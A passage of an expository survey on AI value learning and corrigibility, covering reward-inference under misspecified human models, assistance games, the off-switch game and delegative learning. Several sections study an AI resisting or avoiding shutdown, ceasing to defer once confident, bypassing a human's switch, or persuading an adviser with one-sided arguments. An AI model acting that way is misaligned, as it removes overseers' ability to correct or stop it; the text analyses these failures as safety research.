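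People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Usable priors therefore exist, but agreement doesn't make them correct, and nobody knows how to write them down. One idea is to treat human biases as good shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved, which would give some information about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people mostly aim for reproductive success, which they certainly don't.

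Another possibility is to examine how a person reasons as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are so good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. She reasons differently in each case, so someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program would know which she wants. This works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain.

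Asking people what they want would be easier, but a statement is also a kind of behavior. "I like oranges" fits a perverse H who dislikes oranges and always lies as well as it fits an honest H who likes them. Learning from rankings, as Brown and colleagues did, has the same limitation because it relies on people tending to rank better recordings higher. Developers make the same assumption when they train language models on human comparisons. This seems reasonable in ordinary cases. The assumption that people usually say what they mean is simpler and easier to defend than a full model of how they plan. But it is still part of the prior, and it is weakest where people don't understand what they are comparing.

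Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to inferring values from behavior at all, citing David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be. A choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and he argues that no amount of behavioral data can tell these apart. This overstates the problem, because given a reasonable human model, repeated choices can usually distinguish a whim from a commitment, since the whim fades. He replies that the model itself makes a normative assumption, namely that a person's values fit into a single utility function. He rejects this because he thinks values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he is right, the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth, and no prior over reward functions can fix that.

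### Small errors in the human model

Even if designers accept some normative assumptions and write down a human model, the model won't be perfect. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that using the wrong human model impaired reward inference much more than human irrationality did by itself. One simulated person was so short-sighted that they noticed only a nearby reward and walked to it. A system that assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that a reward further away couldn't be much better.

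Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the human model has to be. They studied a learner that picks the single reward function that makes the data most likely. They first showed that, when actions vary continuously, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth in every state and for every reward function, and the inferred reward parameters can still be wrong by at least half the width of their possible range. They proved this by changing the person's behavior only in tiny intervals around the actions that happen to be in the data. This barely changes the behavior overall, but the learner infers the reward from those actions alone.

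The construction is artificial, as Hong and colleagues say themselves. They also prove a positive result. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average gap between true and modeled behavior (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). Halving the model's error halves the bound. The result requires strong log-concavity, a smoothness condition whose strength is the constant c. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple three-by-three maze that breaks it.

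The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a formula that bounds D when the person is more short-sighted than the model assumes. In one of their test environments, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula guarantees only that D is at most 900 for a person whose discount factor is 0.95. The squared error in the inferred reward can never exceed 4 in that environment, so the bound rules nothing out unless c is above 450.

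Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who were still learning the task. They also collected play from ten real people in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. In every test, the inferred reward became more accurate as the human model did. But the unknown reward in each test was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and they assumed that a perfect model of the person would identify it. The experiments therefore leave out both potential shaping and the Armstrong–Mindermann problem.

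Skalse and Abate (2022) allow any reward function and unlimited data, and work out exactly which errors each standard human model tolerates. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates none. If H usually takes oranges but takes an apple once, a system using this model would infer that H likes both equally. The Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal behavior as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. So a system that assumes H takes the preferred fruit 80% of the time will still get the preference right if the true figure is 60%.

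Learning H's whole ranking is harder than learning H's favourite. Suppose H likes oranges best and pears second, but takes oranges on 60% of mornings, apples on 30% and pears on 10%, because the pears are at the bottom of the bowl. The system learns to buy oranges, but when the shop runs out of them, it buys apples instead of the pears H would prefer. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model guarantees the full ranking only if its only error is in β.

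If the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong, even the guarantee of optimal behavior is lost. This surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct value to give nearly correct behavior, but left that question for later work.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, returned to the question of how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using a new measure of the distance between two reward functions. They first remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and overall scale. The distance is then 0 if the rankings match and 1 if one reward function is the exact opposite of the other. They criticize the ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues used, because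 multiplying every reward by a million changes that distance enormously without changing what anyone prefers. Using the new measure, they conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

The fruit bowl illustrates how this can happen. If H takes oranges 51% of the time, the system infers a slight preference for oranges. If a small habit missing from the model lowers this to 49%, the system infers the opposite preference, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1. This error hardly matters if H barely cares which fruit it gets, but it matters a lot if H cares strongly and chooses carelessly. Under the Boltzmann model, these two cases can produce the same behavior, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behavior unchanged.

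The two groups seem to disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Hong and colleagues tested natural biases in cases where the unknown reward was one number. Skalse and Abate looked for guarantees that cover every possible reward function. An assistant with a narrow job may be closer to the first case, but one that has to learn what a person wants in general is closer to the second.

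A good prior could narrow the gap. Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. If the learner picks from this set whenever something in it fits the data, the human model only has to be robust within the set, and the result is right with at least 95% probability. For example, if each likely reward function rewards just one kind of event, an incorrect discount factor no longer matters. But the guarantee depends on the 95% figure, which has to be justified separately.

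### What more data can fix

More data can make the inference worse if the human model is wrong. Suppose H prefers oranges, but the apples are on top and H is half asleep, so H takes an apple on 60% of mornings. The system assumes that people take the fruit they prefer 80% of the time, and it starts with a 99% probability that H prefers oranges. After ten mornings, with six apples and four oranges, that probability is still 86%, and the system buys oranges. After 100 mornings in the same proportion, its odds are about ten billion to one that H prefers apples.

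| Source of error | Effect of more observations of the same kind | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few choices, or a prior that leans the wrong way but rules nothing out | Corrects the error | More observations |
| Reward functions that differ by potential shaping | None | Different surroundings, or a prior that favors one of them |
| Several planner and reward pairs that predict the same behavior | None | Normative assumptions, or knowledge of how the person reasons |
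| A wrong human model | Can make the system more certain of a wrong answer | A better model |

Trying to avoid the last problem by learning the human model from data brings back the problem before it. In 2019, Rohin Shah and three co-authors tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

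The recent results on potential shaping assume that the person follows a Boltzmann-style model exactly, so they have little bearing on cases where the model is wrong. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a weaker goal than recovering the exact reward. It studies several agents who respond to each other and looks for a reward that preserves their strategic behavior. Even this can be impossible if the learner observes only one fixed pair of policies.

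*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a system that picks one good answer from several produced by an existing model. It learns from examples in which people have marked each answer as good or bad. If the model gives a good answer at least 10% of the time, 47 attempts are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good, but the system still has to recognize which one.

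Whether it can learn to do so depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose there are several questions with two candidate answers each, and the class contains a reward function for every possible way of calling one answer in each pair good and the other bad. Then learning which answer is good in one pair gives no information about the rest, much as yesterday's oatmeal gave no information about today's in the breakfast example. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when there is a limit to how many pairs the class can treat in this way. So designers have to rule out some reward functions before they see any data. The theorem assumes that the true reward function isn't among those ruled out and that people mark every answer correctly.

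## Why uncertainty makes an AI defer, and when it stops

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches a person, infers what they want, and acts on that inference. The method gives the system no reason to ask questions and the person no reason to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model that gives them both reasons. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game. Its two players are a human, H, and an AI. H's reward function is drawn at random from a prior, and only H sees it. Both players then act in the same environment, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward, calculated from that function. Both therefore benefit when the AI learns what H wants, so the AI has a reason to find out and H has a reason to make it clear.

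In one of their examples, H and the AI make office supplies. H can make two items, and then the AI can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 points to H and a staple 0.49, and the AI starts out treating every split between the two as equally likely. If H were working alone, H would make two paperclips. If H does that here, the AI estimates that a paperclip is worth 0.75 points and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 points to H. If H makes one of each instead, H loses 0.02 points, but the AI concludes that H values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 points.

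Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the AI can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over reward functions. So the prior affects everything the AI does, including whether it lets the human stop it.

### The off-switch game

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether this also applies to an AI whose goal is to serve a human, H, but which is unsure what H wants. In the game, the AI is considering an action whose value to H is U, which H knows and the AI doesn't. The AI can act at once, bypassing H. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell H its plan and wait for H to allow the action or press the off switch.

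A rational H allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The expected values are:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The AI waits because H's decision carries information about U, so it doesn't have to value obedience. If only lightning could trip the switch, the AI would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

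If H is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, whatever the AI believes about U. Once H can make mistakes, whether the AI should wait depends partly on its prior.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −40 otherwise, and H makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Then:

- acting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40
- waiting is worth 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 40(1 − p) = 11.5p − 2

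At p = 0.9, acting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.35, so the AI waits. At p = 0.99, acting is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9.385, so it acts. The two values are equal when p is about 0.987. The less reliable H is, the lower the p at which the AI stops deferring. If H is wrong half the time, H's decision carries no information, and the AI never gains by waiting.

| H's error rate | The AI stops deferring when p exceeds |
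|---|---|
| 0% | never |
| 1% | 0.997 |
| 5% | 0.987 |
| 20% | 0.941 |
| 40% | 0.857 |

Here p is the AI's own probability that the action is good, and it may be wrong. If the AI is 99% sure of actions that turn out well only 90% of the time, it acts every time, and H gets 5 points on average instead of 8.35. A little evidence can make an AI this sure. If p starts at 0.9, two observations that are each four times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad raise it to 0.993. The AI stops deferring even if it misreads those observations because its human model is wrong.

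Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is how much better waiting is than the AI's next best option. π(U) is the probability that H allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly H's decision responds to the action's value. C is the event that H overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty, and the second is what the AI would lose if H overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later covered any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

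Sometimes the AI is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. The AI is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the AI has more actions to choose from. In the example above, an AI that put p below about 0.174 would switch itself off without asking.

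### A reward function with the wrong sign

The off-switch result assumes that the designers programmed the AI correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if they didn't. In its game, H recommends an action at each step and the AI decides whether to follow it. A safe option is worth 1 point. A risky option is worth 2 points if a hidden parameter θ is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. Both values are equally likely, and only H knows which is correct.

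There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a sign error, which makes it value the risky option at +54 when the true value is −50. The AI doesn't know that such errors are possible. A faulty AI prefers the risky option whatever θ is, so it takes that option no matter what H recommends. Because it expects H to recommend the best option almost every time, it treats advice against the risky option as a random slip and learns nothing about θ from it. In 5% of games, θ is 1 and the AI is faulty, so H loses 2.5 points averaged over all games. H can't make up the loss, because no other outcome is worth more than 2 points.

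Carey then added an off switch and tried several ways of getting the AI to respect it.

| Design | What the faulty AI does | Can H expect to come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey the switch | Refuses to shut down | No |
| The program forces the AI to obey | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 points |
| Forced to obey, but the AI can avoid the situation where the switch works | Avoids it | No |
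| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an AI without the fault | No, the game is worth 0 |
| As above, but shutdown pays what the AI expects from carrying on, and avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids it | No |

Whether H comes out ahead depends on the numbers Carey chose. With the same payoffs and no switch, H would come out ahead if the chance of a sign error were below about 6%. But a faulty AI refuses to shut down regardless of that chance, because its posterior is over the wrong set of possibilities, and observing H won't fix that. Carey says an erroneous prior could cause the same problem.

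One proposed safeguard has the AI follow H's recommendations for a trial period and keep deferring if it can't predict them well. Carey shows that this could fail if the AI can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and treats them as one action. It would predict H's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then take the bad action every time. He would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The AI would also need no incentive to remove the module, which is the difficulty in the lower half of the table.

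### Running out of uncertainty

The off-switch game also assumes that there is only one decision and that the AI loses nothing by asking H. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on assistance games, relaxes both assumptions. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and H tells it to shut down. The AI correctly concludes that the first action is worse than doing nothing. But the second might be valuable, and 99 rounds remain, so the AI stays on to propose it. The essay's remedy is to let H answer "wait" as well as "shut down", so that "shut down" means nothing else is worth trying.

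If asking carries a penalty, the AI will ask less. In the numerical example, a penalty of 1 point per question lowers the threshold from 0.987 to 0.961. Some reduction is desirable, since people don't want a household robot to ask for permission before picking up each mug.

The essay argues that an AI that fails in these ways usually pauses or waits for more information, and is unlikely to take the action H rejected. That seems right if the AI's beliefs are roughly correct, but Carey's faulty AI does take the rejected action.

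Deference can also end because the AI has learned a lot. As p approaches 1 in the numerical example, the value of acting approaches 10, while that of waiting approaches only 9.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and others call this the problem of fully updated deference: an AI that has learned everything it can from H may have no uncertainty left to make it defer. This may be acceptable if the AI has learned the right preferences. One of the essay's authors gives an example where it hasn't: an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, and when you ask for chocolate, it decides you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

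One reply is to give the AI a prior broad enough to prevent this kind of false certainty. A commenter on the essay argues that even an irrational H isn't much of a problem if the AI has the right human model and its prior over values includes the true ones. On this view, fully updated deference is dangerous only when the human model or the prior is wrong. Another commenter suggests including many different models in the hypothesis class. In the ice cream case, an AI that kept a reasonable probability on the hypothesis that you mean what you say could still revise its conclusion.

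But Carey argues that the AI's prior would have to include uncertainty about everything that could possibly matter, and that nobody can do Bayesian calculations over all possible worlds and values. Designers would have to use approximations, each of which could introduce its own error.

A broad prior also doesn't guarantee that the AI will defer, because waiting for H's answer is valuable only if the AI's hypotheses predict different answers. After long observation, the remaining hypotheses may differ about what H wants but all predict the same answer, like the sensible orange lover and the perverse apple lover in the Armstrong–Mindermann problem. If they all predict that H will press the switch, waiting is worth 0, the same as switching off, and the AI will act if its average estimate of U is above 0.

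### A prior that both sides know

In an assistance game, H knows the reward function and the AI's prior, and needs to know the prior to teach well. In the fruit example, suppose H wants oranges and believes the AI starts with even odds. H takes one orange, expects the AI's probability for apples to fall to 0.2, and stops there. But if the AI actually started at 0.9 for apples, it is now at 0.69 and will buy apples. H would have had to take a second orange to prevent this. With a real system, whose prior may be implicit in millions of learned parameters, H has no easy way to find out what the prior is.

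H and the AI could try to reach agreement by communicating, but this has a drawback too. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) summarizes his earlier finding that even rational agents with unlimited computing power face inherent complexity barriers if they have too many objectives to agree on. He concludes that designers should settle on a small set of values.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a bad prior can leave H unable to correct a robot, and how a different human model can restore H's control. In its example, H and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

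Suppose H wants shape A and the robot gives it a prior of 0.25. The robot assumes that H builds efficiently and isn't trying to send a signal. Someone building shape A would always start at the side, while someone building shape B would do so half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds on shape A, but this only raises its probability to 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If H puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that H wants shape B. Either way, H can't get shape A. The same happens with any prior on shape A below 1/3, even if the robot thinks H is perfectly rational.

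Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that H is thinking about how the robot will react. If H had wanted shape B, H would have put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean shape A. This works for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, and the signals are always the same, so H doesn't need to know the robot's prior.

The method replaces an assumption about the prior with one about H. H has to be nearly perfectly rational and trying to teach, and each goal needs its own signal that H can send without any loss. Suppose H wants shape A 25% of the time, matching the prior, but isn't trying to teach. The ordinary robot always builds shape B, so it is right 75% of the time. The new robot is always right when H wants shape A but only half the time when H wants shape B, so it is right 62.5% of the time overall. If H does teach, the new robot is always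 right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that even if the robot's model of H is wrong, the robot responds more to what H does, which gives H more control. This helps someone who learns the robot's conventions more than someone who never notices them.

### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, H knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes a rational H, a shared reward and a shared, correct prior. It finds that the AI sometimes does best by bypassing the switch.

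In one example, H wants to delete some files and the AI has code that might do it. H knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0 points. If the AI always waits, H can't tell which code it has, so H lets the code run on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. This is worth 1 point on average. H and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. H then knows that the AI has modern code whenever it waits, and the average rises to 1.75 points.

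Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to H's, and that it never needs to defer if H's observations add nothing to the AI's. Giving H more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, H at first knows only whether the version is 1.x or 2.0, and the AI always waits. If H learns the exact version, the AI starts to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send H a limited number of messages can also make it defer less. If the AI can tell H everything it has observed, however, it can always defer without loss.

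In these games, bypassing the switch is in H's interest, because the AI's probabilities and payoffs are correct. If old code on version 2.0 actually wiped the disk, a loss of 100 points instead of 1, an AI with the original payoffs would still run it without asking.

### Learning a prior over houses

Until recently, researchers had only studied assistance games with a small number of possible goals, usually about ten or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns a point, and each incorrect block loses one.

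Because nobody could write down a prior over so many goals by hand, Laidlaw and colleagues drew each goal from a collection of houses, some of which they set aside for testing. A neural network learned from the other houses to predict which type of block the person wanted at each location. It also predicted the person's next action, and the assistant used both predictions to plan. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict and act at the same time, barely helped the person.

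The assistant also needed a model of human behavior. Two models that assumed people choose roughly the best actions predicted real players badly. Their simulated builders finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results with a model that combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded. Its simulated builder finished 26%.

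Real people then tested the assistant and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. People also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than when they worked alone. When someone removed one or two incorrect blocks, the new assistant often removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an AI can learn a useful prior from examples, at least for a narrow task. But the test houses came from the same kind of collection as the training houses, so the results don't show how the assistant would behave with someone who wanted to build a ship. Its mistakes were also easy to undo, since a player can remove an incorrect block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with a large set of written descriptions of tasks that people might want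 done, in which case whoever compiled the set would in effect choose the prior.

### Building deference in

An AI in an assistance game defers only when it expects H to benefit. Some researchers want a firmer commitment to deferring. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts from a version of the off-switch game in which the AI learns from H's stated preferences. The AI has a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions, and both players know this prior. The paper proves that if H sometimes makes mistakes, the AI will stay under H's supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about H's preferences instead of relying on a single best guess.

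They also object to forcing people to choose between two answers, as developers often do when they collect preferences to train language models. Someone who cares about two things they can't trade off against each other may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes people have a single scale of value will treat the switch as an error, and the more errors it expects from H, the less it defers. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare the options, and have the AI learn several utility functions instead of one. Designers would no longer have to assume a single scale, but they would have to decide how many utility functions to include.

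For shutdown, they propose that H's instruction take absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. "Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to this kind of ranking, in which one value is infinitely more important than another. Under this ranking, the AI no longer has to weigh a shutdown instruction against its estimate of what H wants.

Nayebi works out a similar idea in more detail. His AI maximizes a weighted sum of five terms: deferring to H, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large impacts, and doing its task. The impact term adapts Turner's attainable utility preservation. The weights fall in that order, and the gaps between them are large enough that the AI can't gain by giving up deference for something else. One of the conditions is

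α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

where α₁, α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on deference, truth, low impact and the task, and B is the largest possible size of the task reward. Acting without asking changes the deference term from +1 to −1, a loss of 2α₁. The most it could gain on the other three terms is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, so the condition ensures that acting is never worth it.

Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in a one-round game then waits for H, whatever either side can observe and even if H makes mistakes. The result doesn't depend on the AI's prior over what H wants, because the AI gets a reward for the act of waiting. A sign error like Carey's in the task term wouldn't change this if the term stayed within its limits, but a sign error in the deference term would be disastrous. Nayebi also proves that when the AI learns the terms approximately, the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional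 to its learning and planning errors. He extends the guarantee to games with many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs.

The drawback is that the AI will wait even when waiting makes H worse off. In the file-deletion game, always waiting would earn 1 point instead of 1.75 if the AI couldn't tell H which code it had. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the AI send messages. If it told H the truth about the code, H could make every decision with full information, and always waiting would earn 2 points.

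Nayebi also shows that an AI can meet his conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, he assumes that H presses the switch whenever the planned action looks worse than shutdown, given what H can observe and what the AI has said. This is a strong assumption if the AI's plans are hard to understand. He also assumes that shutdown is worth at least zero on average under the prior over states of the world. So a good prior is still needed to guarantee that H will benefit, though not to guarantee that the AI will defer.

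## Irreversible mistakes and bounds on regret

In the Minecraft experiment, a player could remove any block the assistant got wrong. Other mistakes are traps, actions whose harm nobody can undo. Most theorems about learning from experience do not hold in a world that may contain a trap.

### Two levers

Suppose an AI has 1,000 days to use two levers. In one possible world, lever A gives 1 point a day forever and lever B destroys everything. In the other, their effects are swapped. Both worlds are equally likely beforehand. An AI that pulls a lever without advice gets either 1,000 points or nothing, so on average it loses half of what it could have had. An AI that never pulls a lever loses all of it. Without advice, no plan does better than guessing, because the AI can't tell the two worlds apart before its first pull, and a wrong pull can't be undone.

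Now suppose the wrong lever just earns nothing that day. The AI can try lever A and switch to B if A earns nothing. It loses at most 1 point this way, whether it has 1,000 days or a million. In most reinforcement learning guarantees, the learner tries everything, and the loss from trying becomes negligible over time. If there are traps, the loss grows in proportion to the time available.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two mirrored environments like these to show that every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls its version the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

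Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a learner can recover from every mistake, or that it returns to its starting point after each attempt. Some instead compare the learner only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. An AI that has destroyed everything would meet that standard perfectly from then on, since all its remaining actions are equally worthless. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees like these for a general enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on an expensive spaceship.

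### What averaging over a prior buys

No algorithm can avoid traps without some prior knowledge. A subjective regret bound gives that knowledge a formal role. Let ζ(μ) be the prior probability of environment μ, V*(μ) the value of the best policy for someone who knew that μ was the true environment, and V(π, μ) the value that the AI's policy π gets there. The expected regret is

Reg(π) = Σ_μ ζ(μ) × (V*(μ) − V(π, μ))

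and the bound is a theorem that this sum is at most some small number.

Averaging regret over the prior weights a trap by its prior probability. If the prior gives 99% to the world where lever A gives the reward, an AI that pulls A at once has an expected regret of 10 points out of 1,000. A worst-case guarantee must be far weaker, because the AI loses all 1,000 points in the other world.

A bound on average regret also limits the regret in each environment that the prior includes. If the average regret is at most r, the regret in an environment with prior weight w is at most r/w. For the unlikely lever world, this limit is 10/0.01, or 1,000 points, which is the most that could be lost there anyway. The bound doesn't limit regret in environments that the prior leaves out.

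### Handing over to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, the prior knowledge comes partly from a person. In each round, the AI either acts or hands the decision to an adviser, whose action takes effect as if the AI had taken it. The AI then sees what the adviser did and what happened. It starts with a finite number N of hypotheses, all equally likely, each describing both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves.

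Kosoy assumes that the adviser is "sane" under every hypothesis. A sane adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation has at least a small fixed chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. The adviser can otherwise be quite incompetent. For example, if no available action destroyed long-term value, an adviser who chose at random would count as sane.

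The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the algorithm takes it. If the adviser would never take it under at least one hypothesis, the algorithm lets the adviser act instead.

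In the lever problem, a sane adviser pulls only A in one world and only B in the other. The AI doesn't know which world it is in, so it can't treat either lever as safe and lets the adviser choose. If the adviser pulls A, the AI rules out the world where A destroys everything and can pull A itself from then on. Deferring once reduces the expected loss from half the attainable value to zero.

The AI also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Otherwise it might keep handing over because of a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. Discarding hypotheses means the AI takes calculated risks, and the regret bound has to allow for them.

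With suitable settings, the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^¼, where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds the AI plans ahead. The factor (1 − γ)^¼ is 0.1 for an AI that plans 10,000 rounds ahead and 0.01 for one that plans 100 million rounds ahead. The number of handovers grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon. But the constant grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so if N doubles, the AI has to plan about 64 times further ahead to get the same bound.

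This theorem is more about avoiding traps than learning what someone wants, because the AI can observe its reward. An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is a special case of an assistance game, because the adviser knows the environment and the reward function and the AI knows neither. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, that version needed the stronger assumption that the adviser is more likely to choose the best action than any other.

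Even a merely sane adviser may be hard to find. One critic imagined an AI that wants to make paperclips and builds a complicated gadget, which the adviser doesn't realize is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that a careful adviser wouldn't build a gadget they didn't understand, so the AI couldn't build it either. To carry out a complicated plan, the AI would first have to write an explanation that the adviser could have produced and would find convincing. She conceded that this isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the AI could write down only the arguments for its plan.

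### Asking for help without a list of hypotheses

Plaut and colleagues also let an AI ask a person for help, but their AI doesn't start with a list of hypotheses about the environment. They assume that it can measure how similar two situations are and that what it learns in one situation mostly applies in similar ones. It acts by itself in familiar situations and asks a mentor in unfamiliar ones. For example, a doctor could supervise an AI surgeon and take over in tricky cases.

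They prove that the AI's average performance approaches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible and it never sees the same situation twice. Kosoy's theorem covers only a finite number of situations, but her AI can eventually do better than its adviser, while theirs is guaranteed only to match its mentor.

The bound on the AI's total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the average regret per step over a million steps is about 0.03 with one dimension and about 0.53 with ten. With ten dimensions, getting the average down to 0.1 would take 10²² steps. Real situations have far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but not that it is practical.

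The proof builds on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), where the AI's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. They multiply the chances of avoiding it in each round instead of adding up rewards. An AI that is 99.9% safe in every round has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds, so its risk per round has to keep falling the longer it works.

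### Learning from questions

In Kosoy's proposal for dialogic reinforcement learning, an AI learns from a user's answers to its questions. The AI has a prior over possible realities, which include the environment, the user's reward function and the user's beliefs. Kosoy measures the AI's regret against the best policy given what the user believes, which is an easier standard than the best policy given the truth.

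If the user thinks the two lever worlds are equally likely and nobody can find out more, an AI that pulls a lever at random has no regret by this measure. The AI also has no regret if the user is 90% sure that the wrong lever is the right one and the AI pulls it. The measure is how well the AI serves the user according to the user's own beliefs, so low regret doesn't protect a user whose beliefs are badly wrong.

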